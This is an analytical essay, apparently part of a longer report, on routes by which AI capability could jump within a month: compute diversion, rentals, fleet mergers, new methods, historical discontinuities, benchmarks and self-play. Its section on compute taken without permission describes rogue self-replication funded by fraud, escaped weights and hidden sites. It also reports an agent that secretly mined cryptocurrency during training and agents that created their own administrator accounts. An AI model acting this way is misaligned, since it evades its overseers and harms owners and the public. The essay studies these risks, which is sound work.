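The fleets have grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But even fast annual growth adds little in a month. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, a growth rate of about 12 per cent a month.

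Moving chips between uses can have a much larger effect. If a model runs on a tenth of a developer's chips and the developer gives it the rest, its compute rises tenfold. At a growth rate of 4x a year, the same increase would take about 20 months.

How much a model's compute could rise depends on the share of its company's compute it already uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and training, and inference. Anthropic used a slightly larger share for research and training. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models that year, while its revenue and profit margin imply that it spent about $2.7 billion on inference. A flagship model that already serves most of a company's customers might therefore be using close to half of the company's compute, so its share could only about double. A new model that a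 few researchers are testing on 1 per cent of the compute could get 100 times as much, and it is also the model that people have had the least time to study.

Taking chips from customers would cost a developer revenue and break its service commitments. Taking them from research is easier because nobody outside the company would notice. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that most research compute goes to experiments and other preparatory work, so much of it can be interrupted.

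Copying the model onto the extra machines takes very little time. Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters and published weights, takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). A 100-gigabit-per-second network link could move that in 40 seconds. Engineers would need longer to stop other jobs and deal with faults, but probably days rather than months.

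Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs could also get chips from their parent companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly three times as many as DeepMind uses. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers have contracts. Much of the rest runs services such as recommendations. Google's managers could still decide that an emergency justified interrupting both the cloud business and these services.

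### Renting, merging and building

Small amounts of compute are available within days. Epoch AI reports that cloud companies often rent out hundreds or low thousands of chips for weeks or months, and that Google Cloud takes reservations between six hours and three days ahead. Rentals of this size are less than 1 per cent of any fleet in the table.

Renting computing power on a large scale is possible when somebody has a large cluster to spare. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced a deal with SpaceX for all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, which would give it access to more than 220,000 chips within the month (*Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*). Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 276,000 H100-equivalents, equal to 23 per cent of Anthropic's estimated fleet the previous December and a smaller share of its fleet by May.

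This is probably close to the most that a developer can rent in a month. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that, according to Elon Musk, SpaceX could lease out the site because it had moved its training to a newer one, Colossus 2. Few owners have a spare cluster of this size. Chip rental prices had also risen by about 30 per cent that year, according to Epoch AI, so a developer in a hurry would have to outbid customers already short of compute.

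A government could go further by merging fleets. The five fleets in the table total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, 3.5 times OpenAI's fleet and five times Anthropic's. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. If a government had somehow given all of them to OpenAI, OpenAI's compute would have increased about ninefold.

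The United States is in the best position to merge computing power. Epoch AI finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. China has less to merge. Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

A merger would face legal and technical delays. A court might block a seizure, but perhaps not within a month. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills almost two months after it began. Developers also use different chips. Anthropic already runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, but a developer that uses only Nvidia's would have to adapt its software before it could use Google's. A merged fleet would therefore start with the chips the model can already run on and add the others later.

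Building new capacity is too slow. Epoch AI gives these typical lead times:

| Source of compute | Spending | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| Building a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
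| Building an advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Builders can sometimes beat these times. They completed the first Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, but that is still four months. Larger sites take longer. Among those that Epoch AI tracks, reaching one gigawatt takes 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction. Starting with a finished shell doesn't help much either, since Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between completing a roof and switching on the first machines.

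New capacity could still arrive during the month if somebody had started building it years earlier. In November 2026 the largest site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.04 gigawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). All of OpenAI's computing drew on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Developers open such sites in stages, so a gigawatt does not normally arrive in one month.

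### From one training cluster to millions of copies

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Its cluster must perform:

*5 × 10²⁶ / 7.8 million ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second*

A finished model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter that the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, and the same cluster could produce:

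*6.4 × 10¹⁹ / (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 320 million tokens per second*

At ten tokens per second each, that makes 32 million streams of text. Ten tokens are seven or eight English words, so each stream produces text about three times as fast as a person speaks. The calculation assumes that:

- the developer gives the whole training cluster to this one model;
- the chips perform as many useful operations per second in inference as in training;
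- reading instructions and looking back over earlier text cost nothing;
- the chips have enough memory for everything that each stream has to keep track of;
- each stream runs day and night and always has useful work.

The second assumption is too generous. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips must fetch its parameters from memory again for each token, so their arithmetic units sit idle much of the time. If inference uses the chips a tenth as efficiently as training does, the cluster supports 3.2 million streams.

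Measurements on real chips allow a rough check of this discount. Epoch AI modelled how fast Nvidia's newest chips could run Kimi K2.6 and adjusted the model to fit 111 test runs of its predecessor. Such chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or some eight million H100-equivalents. The cluster in the example would need about 214,000 H100-equivalents if each performed 10¹⁵ operations per second at 30 per cent efficiency, which is 2.7 per cent as many. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion parameters per token, so the example's model should be about three times as slow. Scaling the results accordingly gives:

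| Text read for each 1,000 tokens written | Nvidia's newest chips worldwide | Example cluster, at 10 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens per second | 17 million streams |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens per second | 5 million streams |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens per second | 430,000 streams |

The discounted figure of 3.2 million falls within this range, but it is too high for agents that keep a long history of their work in context, as agents on long tasks often do. Half a million is a better guess for those agents.

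This cluster would have been about 12 per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The whole fleet could run about eight times as many streams. It could also repeat the 90-day training run in about 11 days, if the developer could make all of its sites work together on one model at the same efficiency. That is a large assumption, since the sites are far apart and have different chips. Even so, a month may be long enough for training if a developer is willing to stop everything else.

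### Longer reasoning, faster copies and more copies

A developer can use extra compute to let a model reason for longer. AISI tested this on simulated computer networks in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). Raising an agent's budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved its progress by up to 59 per cent, and AISI saw no plateau. Each tenfold increase in compute added roughly the same amount of progress. A developer that increased a model's compute tenfold would get one such gain, and a second would take a hundred times the original compute.

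More reasoning can make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, for example because irrelevant details distracted them. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out such failures, so longer reasoning may not usually hurt, but the results show that a developer can't count on more compute to correct a model's weaknesses.

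Genewein and colleagues leave open how capability grows with effective compute. If each equal gain in capability requires multiplying compute again, progress is slow even when compute grows exponentially. If capability rises in proportion to compute, ten times the compute would be transformative. The results on reasoning time are closer to the first case, though they cover only existing models on particular tasks.

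Extra compute can also make each copy faster, up to a limit. When fewer streams share a group of chips, each stream runs faster but the group produces less text in total. Epoch AI estimates that each step has a delay of about 5 milliseconds that more chips don't remove, so one stream can take at most about 200 steps a second. A small helper model that predicts the next few tokens can raise output to about three tokens per step, which puts the limit at around 600 tokens per second. That is 60 times the speed in the example, but it requires running far fewer copies. A speed-up of thousands of times would need different hardware or a different kind of model.

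In practice, a sudden gain in compute mostly lets more copies of an AI run. Whether they amount to a superhuman system depends on how well they work together. Genewein and colleagues set their bar for superintelligence at hundreds of thousands of person-years of expert work. In one month, 3.2 million streams would produce about 267,000 years of continuous work, which is roughly the same quantity.

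The difficulty is that much work has to happen in order. If a fraction *s* of a task can't be divided up, *n* copies can speed it up by at most:

*1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)*

By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a research project consists of steps that must be done one after another, even a million copies of an AI can't finish it more than ten times as fast as one copy. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them may not catch an error.

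*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 configurations. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, teams with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. The teams were small and used models that are now old, but the planning result fits Amdahl's law, since the extra agents mostly added communication work.

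Web research also divides easily among agents. Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that a lead agent with several helpers scored 90 per cent higher than a single agent on its internal test. The group of agents used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent typically does, so part of the improvement came from using more compute.

The largest known group of agents to organise itself had about 700 members and attacked Hugging Face. Their message board suggests that hundreds of agents can coordinate without a human manager. But nobody has measured how much less a smaller group would have achieved, and breaking into computers is unusually well suited to large groups, because one success is enough and the other agents can copy it. Designing a new drug or running a company involves more steps that depend on one another.

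Ten times the compute could therefore turn a model that is already as good as leading experts into something like a very large expert organisation within days. It would do much less for a model that fails at long projects, because there would then be ten times as many copies failing in similar ways. (Copies that share what they learn might do better, which is a matter of data more than of chips.)

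### Chips that pile up during a pause

Some people worry that pausing AI development would create an overhang. If developers stopped training larger models while factories kept making chips, years of delayed progress could arrive all at once when the pause ended.

AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens when a pause ends. In one, an underlying curve of progress continues during the pause, and developers quickly catch up with it. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years. The real effect would presumably fall between the two. A sudden jump also requires the pause to end suddenly, which could happen if a rule expired on a fixed date, a court struck it down, or the government repealed it after alarming news about a foreign rival.

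If a developer's compute keeps growing fourfold a year, OpenAI's fleet would have grown by about 4 per cent during its 11-day pause in September, and a fleet would grow by about 17 per cent during a six-week delay like Anthropic's. Neither increase could cause much of a jump. After a two-year pause, a developer would have 16 times as much compute, and a training run that once took 90 days could in principle take less than a week.

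Developers would probably not catch up fully, however. They learn from each training run how to do the next, so a sudden jump to a run 16 times as large would probably waste some of the compute. As AI Impacts notes, progress also brings in revenue, investors, skilled staff and useful data. A pause would reduce all of them. Growth in computing power depends on revenue and investment, so a developer with nothing new to sell might not keep quadrupling its fleet. A rule that made chips scarcer or more expensive would also leave a smaller stockpile.

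This worry leads some people to favour developing AI as fast as possible, because if the best AIs always needed most of the world's chips, no breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of copies. The argument has some merit. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the top two started with a 20 per cent share and their compute kept growing a third faster than the world's, they would use about 80 per cent within five years, leaving little for anyone to divert.

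If Anyone Builds It replies that an AI large enough to need much of the world's compute might be clever enough to find far more efficient designs, and that hardware is freed up anyway when training ends. It adds that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then rushed to build much more hardware, which increases the stock of chips. Altman's conduct doesn't show that the argument is wrong, but the point about training weakens it considerably, because developers who use every available chip to train a model will have all of those chips free when they finish.

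A pause in release could end in a more sudden jump than a pause in training, because the developer may already have a finished model while the fleet grows. After a pause in training, the developer must still train a stronger model. If a developer held back a superhuman model for a year and lifted the limit after its fleet had quadrupled, the number of copies could rise from a few test runs to millions within days. AI Impacts suggests raising the ceiling on training gradually, and increasing the number of copies gradually would reduce this danger in the same way.

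### Compute taken without permission

An AI might also get compute that nobody meant to give it. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes one way this could happen. First, a model's weights escape, perhaps because someone steals them or the AI copies itself out. The copies then earn money, for instance through online fraud, and use the money to rent or buy chips to run more copies. They spread across many hidden sites to avoid shutdown.

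METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale growth of this kind. It estimated that rogue agents with 5 per cent of the market for one type of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents might get around identity checks with shell companies or buy ordinary gaming chips. But gaming chips are poorly suited to the largest models, because even the best have only about 32 gigabytes of memory. A model the size of Kimi K2.6 would need at least 16 chips with fast connections between them to run at a useful speed.

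AISI tested the necessary skills in *RepliBench* (2025), a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, copying out weights, installing a model on new machines and keeping it there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, did well in most groups of tasks. It could rent cloud servers and copy out weights protected by simple security, but models struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that success in simplified tests of self-replication had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent.

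The main obstacle is probably staying hidden while running a very large model, because a cluster draws a lot of electricity, produces heat and costs its owner money. Breaking into computers used to be the main obstacle, but the hacking results of 2026 suggest that it no longer is.

A model has already misused chips during training. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers connected with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an agent they built called ROME. When their cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, the researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but they traced the traffic to ROME. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and had used some of the chips assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency, without being instructed to.

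The episode is weaker evidence of power-seeking than it may sound. The researchers explain the behaviour as a side effect of training by trial and reward. Their account is short, and nobody outside the project has checked it. The agent took no chips from anyone else and isn't known to have spent any money. Still, the episode shows that a model can divert compute without being told to, and that the people training it may at first blame someone else.

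OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when its fleet averaged roughly a million H100-equivalents, so each cost about $16,000 a year. At that price, a rogue AI with an income of $300 million a year could rent around 19,000, though it would probably pay more and get fewer. Even 19,000 is only about 1 per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and 7 per cent of Colossus 1. The income would also take time to build up, so the AI could rent less in the first month.

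That is far too little to train a frontier model in a month, but running one takes much less. With the same tenfold discount as before, 19,000 H100-equivalents could support about 280,000 streams, or about 38,000 if each had to keep a long history in context. Either group would be far larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Whether it would be superhuman depends on the model, as it does for copies a developer runs deliberately.

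A model that stayed inside its developer's systems could get as much compute with less effort. One per cent of OpenAI's fleet in December 2025 was about 17,000 H100-equivalents, already installed, powered and connected. Research clusters also have gaps in their use, which Epoch AI attributes to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so a small diversion might go unnoticed. The agents at OpenAI that created their own administrator accounts in July had some of the access this would require. The developer could still cut off such a model, and would not have to find copies one by one on rented machines around the world.

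## A better method on existing hardware

In this route, people discover something that existing AI lacks, such as a new architecture (the basic design of a model), a new way of training or a working memory. They then use it on the chips that developers already have, a stock that took years to build. The discovery might fix a weakness such as failing at long projects, which ten times as many chips would do little to fix.

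Today's developers train a large model to predict human text, refine it in several further stages and then freeze its parameters. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this is not enough for human-level AI. Researchers are trying to add features such as longer memory, an internal model of how the world works, and continual learning. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes continual learning as a plausible missing piece because current AI struggles to learn from experience. Genewein and colleagues call these additions evolutions of the current method because large teams already work on them with frontier models. They consider more radical changes, or paradigm shifts, nearly impossible to forecast. Some of the shifts they mention, such as analog computing, could not happen within a month because they would need new hardware.

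### From discovery to use

The table gives rough times for each step.

| Step | Rough time | Could it fit into a month? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the idea | Months to decades | Only if the work is nearly finished when the month begins |
| Checking it on small models | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Making it work at full scale | Weeks to months | Only if it needs little new software |
| Adding software, such as a memory, to a finished model | Days to weeks, with no training | Yes |
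| Training an existing model further | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Training a large new model from scratch | About 90 days | Only if the developer uses most of its chips |
| Testing for safety | Days to months | Yes, if managers cut it short |
| Starting many copies | Hours to days | Yes |

Developers could take a method that improves an existing model from discovery to large-scale use within a month. They might check the method for a week, train the model for two weeks, test it for a few days and then run it on thousands of chips. A new architecture would be much harder to fit into a month. Even if a fleet like OpenAI's could finish a 90-day training run in 11 days, engineers would first have to write and debug the software for a design that nobody had trained at that scale. The month would also have room for only two such runs, so one failed run would use up most of the spare time.

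The method also affects which safeguards remain. If developers add a memory to a finished model, the model keeps its trained refusals, although new abilities may make them less effective. A model trained from scratch starts with no refusals, and monitoring software built around how the old model behaves may miss the new one's misbehaviour.

### Why one discovery might cause a jump

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that models disputes about AI risk, describes two ways a discovery could cause a sudden jump in capability without self-improvement, if only software is missing. Only a few breakthroughs may remain, so that each covers much of the remaining distance. Or the last discovery may be a "missing gear", a part without which the others don't work. The example is a software copy of a human brain, which, when 99 per cent finished, presumably can't do anything like 99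 per cent of what a brain does.

The number of remaining breakthroughs is hard to estimate. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* tentatively counts three major paradigms in AI's history (hand-coded knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs. It defines "few" as up to two more paradigms and nine more breakthroughs. The computer scientist Stuart Russell lists four breakthroughs that AI still needs, including cumulative learning and the ability to manage one's own thinking. Four seems few by this standard, but each might turn out to be a series of smaller discoveries.

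Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known argument for a sudden jump in AI ability compares humans with chimpanzees. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells it, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase changed little, but the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. AI might likewise improve a little each time developers make their models larger, until one more increase makes it far more capable.

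Even if the comparison holds, it suggests a transition of about a year. About seven million years of evolution separate chimpanzees from humans, out of roughly 500 million since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more detailed case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks large language models will never reach superintelligence and that somebody will eventually discover a different method, closer to how the brain learns. His evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning system. The instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, and humans invented farming, science and computers with the same brain design. Byrnes therefore expects the core of intelligence to be fairly simple, although researchers have not found it after decades of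 work.

He then estimates what would happen after the discovery:

- Training an AI of human level and human speed would take about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides, and so would running it. The world's existing chips could then run hundreds of millions of copies.
- Training from scratch to adult human level would take perhaps two weeks.
- Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research.
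- In calendar time, the transition would take between zero and two years. At the low end, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps within the same week.

The research estimate is so low because the two kinds of AI learn differently. A language model gets most of its ability from imitating human text, so it becomes useful quickly but may struggle to go beyond what people know. Byrnes compares the brain-like method to AlphaZero, which started from nothing. Most of the work was in reaching the level of a skilled human, and going far beyond that took little more. AI research by AI could shorten the transition further, but Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on it.

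Only the low end of Byrnes's range fits into a month. A team of 20 people can do less than two person-years of work in that time, so it could not finish a project that needed 30. Byrnes also presents the numbers as guesses, and in the post he doesn't defend his estimate of computing power. The cortex shows that a powerful learning method is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that engineers would go from a first working version to superintelligence in a few weeks.

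If Byrnes is right about computing power, though, many safeguards would do little. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could train such a system, so monitoring the largest data centres would help only slightly. He also thinks superintelligence could arrive while its developers were still exploring what they had made, before they had released anything.

### Why a weaker version usually comes first

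Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has long disagreed with Yudkowsky on this question. He argues that if people can build something impressive this year, they could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful version last year. He therefore expects the world's output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. However, Astral Codex Ten reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, and by his definition a fast takeoff can last much longer than a month.

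He responds to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution didn't select for scientific ability. Chimpanzees gained little from being better at designing technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at it could go unused for millions of years. AI companies, by contrast, look for anything that makes their models more useful. If a simple change made a product ten times better, somebody would probably find an early form of it and sell it.

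Yudkowsky agrees that progress should look different when people aim for general ability, but he doubts that an AI with most of a human's abilities must come before one with all of them. Christiano's reply still weakens the comparison a good deal, because the chimpanzee case depends on an ability that evolution had neglected, while AI companies spend billions of dollars improving the abilities of their systems.

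Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. He offers a few counterexamples, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and points out that a simple idea can be hard to find. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize, and the proof might still be elegant. But few people were working on suitcases, and a proof is all or nothing, whereas a useful machine can usually be somewhat worse and still be worth having.

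Byrnes's better argument is that he can't think of a bottleneck that would make progress gradual after the discovery of a brain-like method. Such a bottleneck would have to take a long time to remove. It would also have to let early systems do impressive things while keeping them well short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of work.

Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power language models need for a given level of performance falls three- to sixfold a year, and they attribute this mostly to many small improvements. If a new method also needed many small improvements, its early versions would be weak. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replies that these gains come from language models' heavy use of data and computing power, so a brain-like method wouldn't need them. He may be right, but nobody has a working brain-like system to test this on.

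A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* also objects that developers could combine a new method with existing language models, or train it partly by imitation. The combination would probably become useful before the new method could do much alone, so people would see a series of improving hybrids. This seems likely if the parts work well together, since developers would want to keep the abilities they had already paid for. The hybrids would make the transition more gradual, but they might also make it happen sooner.

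### Jumps in the history of technology

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts tried to find out how often technological progress jumps ahead of its earlier trend. It looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, chose measures of performance, collected historical data, and calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate each new record represented. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

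The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. They called a jump "robust" if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Across 38 trends, they found 88 jumps, 39 of them large. These jumps came from 63 events, but only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. The first nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

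Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculates that the trends studied averaged about one large, robust jump per thousand years, but that these jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of all progress. Both figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain them.

Several of the ten cases look like missing gears, where a technology can't do a task until it gains one missing capability. Early aeroplanes got faster every year but couldn't fly far enough to set a record for crossing the Atlantic. The first nonstop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. An AI agent could similarly improve at each part of a project for years but finish no long project until its memory or reliability passed a threshold. Anyone tracking the range of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming, though,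 and the same may be true of an agent's memory.

Other results favour Christiano. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for the other measures. Grace also found more jumps in secondary features than in measures of what a product is mainly for. The Paris Gun of the First World War shot about 25 times as high as the previous record known to Grace, possibly because the German army wanted to frighten Parisians and accepted poor accuracy in return. This fits the idea that sudden gains are more common where people haven't been trying hard to improve.

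But AI Impacts' ten-year threshold could exclude jumps that would matter a great deal in a field as fast as AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has recently risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI scores GPT-4, from March 2023, at 125.8 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 167. At the recent pace, that 41-point gain amounts to about three years of progress, so AI Impacts would not have counted it even if a single discovery had produced it in a month.

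AI has sometimes made a few years' worth of progress at once, at least on single tasks. AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, was a few years ahead of the trend, though that trend was very short. The best chess program of 2008 was four years ahead of an otherwise smooth trend. The historical study is therefore good evidence against a sudden jump of a century's progress, but much weaker evidence against a jump of five years.

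### What test scores reveal

A sudden rise in a score can come from the scoring. Genewein and colleagues cite research, including a 2023 paper by Schaeffer and others, suggesting that at least some apparently sudden abilities are artefacts of the measure. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if it completes them all. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

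*score = p¹⁰*

A model that gets 60 per cent of the steps right scores 0.6 per cent. At 80 per cent it scores 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it scores 60 per cent. The model improves steadily at the steps, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A test that gave credit for each step would show the improvement throughout.

This explains the suddenness, but a sudden change can still be harmful. An AI that can complete nine of the ten stages of a break-in may get nothing until it can complete the tenth. If real tasks are all-or-nothing, steady progress can suddenly change what an AI can do to the world. Scores for partial progress would give some warning.

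The most striking recent example of a rising score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI must work out how to act in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best frontier model at the test's release in March scored 0.5 per cent. The foundation measured 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The three scores are directly comparable, and about half of the rise took only 41 days.

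The research took longer than 41 days, because different companies built Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra and worked on them in parallel for months before release. The near-zero score in March may also have hidden progress, as in the ten-step example, although ARC-AGI-3 has its own scoring rules.

Models improved enormously at one kind of task, but their general ability, as far as the broader index measures it, kept growing at about the same rate. Epoch AI describes the index's rise since September 2024 as linear. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points higher than GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier, and this is only slightly faster than the usual pace.

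Grace describes a similar mismatch in the first transatlantic telegraph. In 1858 it cut the time to send a very short message from more than a week to hours, a jump of about 2,000 years by AI Impacts' measure. But it transmitted so slowly that a ship would still have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 likewise doesn't establish that a model can run a company or design a drug.

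The steady index isn't conclusive either. An average of many tests can hide a jump in the one ability that matters most, and how smooth a curve looks depends partly on the scale. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. This makes steady doubling appear as a straight line, while on an ordinary scale it curves steeply upward. Yudkowsky similarly argues that progress may surprise people when it happens and still look gradual afterwards, once they know what to measure.

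The index includes one recent change of method. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. The o1-mini model scored 136.6 that September and o1 scored 142.7 in December, though both estimates are uncertain by a few points. That gain of six points in about three months would take roughly five months at 14 points a year. The new method mainly sped up progress. High-temperature superconductors had a similar effect in the 1980s, when a new class of materials raised the record temperature for superconductivity from about 30 kelvin to 125 over about two years.

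The quickest gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from changing the software around a finished model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software for connecting models to the test and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Developers can make such a change in days, so better software is the form of this route that fits most easily into a month. To produce a superhuman system, it would have to bring gains of that size on long, unrelated projects as well as on one set of games.

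## Data: learning from use and from self-made practice

An AI system can become more capable without a new design or more chips if it suddenly gets much more data to learn from. It might read what people have written, practise on problems it makes for itself, or learn from the work it does for users. Self-made practice has produced superhuman play at chess within hours, but such speed is much harder to reach in most other mental work.

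### What is left to read

Bostrom called human knowledge that a new AI could quickly absorb "content overhang". An AI that understood text as well as a person but had read very little might improve enormously in its first weeks of reading. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* thought it likely that little of this overhang was left, and today's language models have been trained on much of what is public. Images and video may last longer than text as a source of new material, according to Genewein and colleagues, but people may not produce those fast enough either.

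A lot of private material remains, such as company emails, medical records and unpublished research. A developer could get access to some of it within a month if a large customer or a government gave permission. Much of it would teach a model how particular organisations work, which is useful but far from superhuman ability.

Another objection is that Bostrom's argument starts from a system that could become superintelligent just by reading, and nobody knows how to build one. So the speed at which a system absorbs a library matters less than the time its developers take to produce a more capable version. This objection is convincing for today's models, but it would be weaker for a system that could turn its own experience into new skills, because that system could improve without waiting for the next version.

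### How AlphaZero learned chess in hours

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone. It began by playing random moves against itself. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search used these estimates to look ahead before each move. The search usually found better moves than the network did alone, so the network was trained to match the search's choices and to predict the result of the game. The improved network then made later searches better.

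AlphaZero needed about 20 million games, played over four hours, to reach superhuman play, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). The version that beat Stockfish, the best chess program of the time, had played about 44 million games in nine hours. A person who played ten games a day would need almost 5,500 years to play 20 million. DeepMind generated that many in four hours by using 5,000 specialised chips, and a single chip would have needed more than two years.

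The original AlphaGo learned partly from human games of Go, and the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol took several months to train. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from self-play and outperformed the original after 36 hours of training. It also ran on four of Google's chips, while the original used 48.

Board games suit this method unusually well. The rules are exact, so a simulated game is as good as a real one. Every game ends with an unambiguous result, and losing does no harm. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, so the practice never becomes too easy.

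Self-driving cars developed along a similar path to AlphaZero but took decades instead of hours, according to a comparison by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cited in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Safety and practical constraints limited how quickly each round of driving could improve the next.

### Practice that a computer can check

Mathematics and programming are closer to chess because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program. Developers therefore have a model attempt a problem many times, then train it to make the successful attempts more likely. Genewein and colleagues report that training stages that often consist of such exercises and carefully selected data have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. They also cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated, many with proofs in Lean, a language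 that lets a computer verify every step.

Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that a task must be not only checkable but also "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that practised buying things on its site. Developers can build replicas of websites for agents to practise on, and better coding agents should make this cheaper. But nobody can replay an election or the founding of a company thousands of times to find out which decision made the difference.

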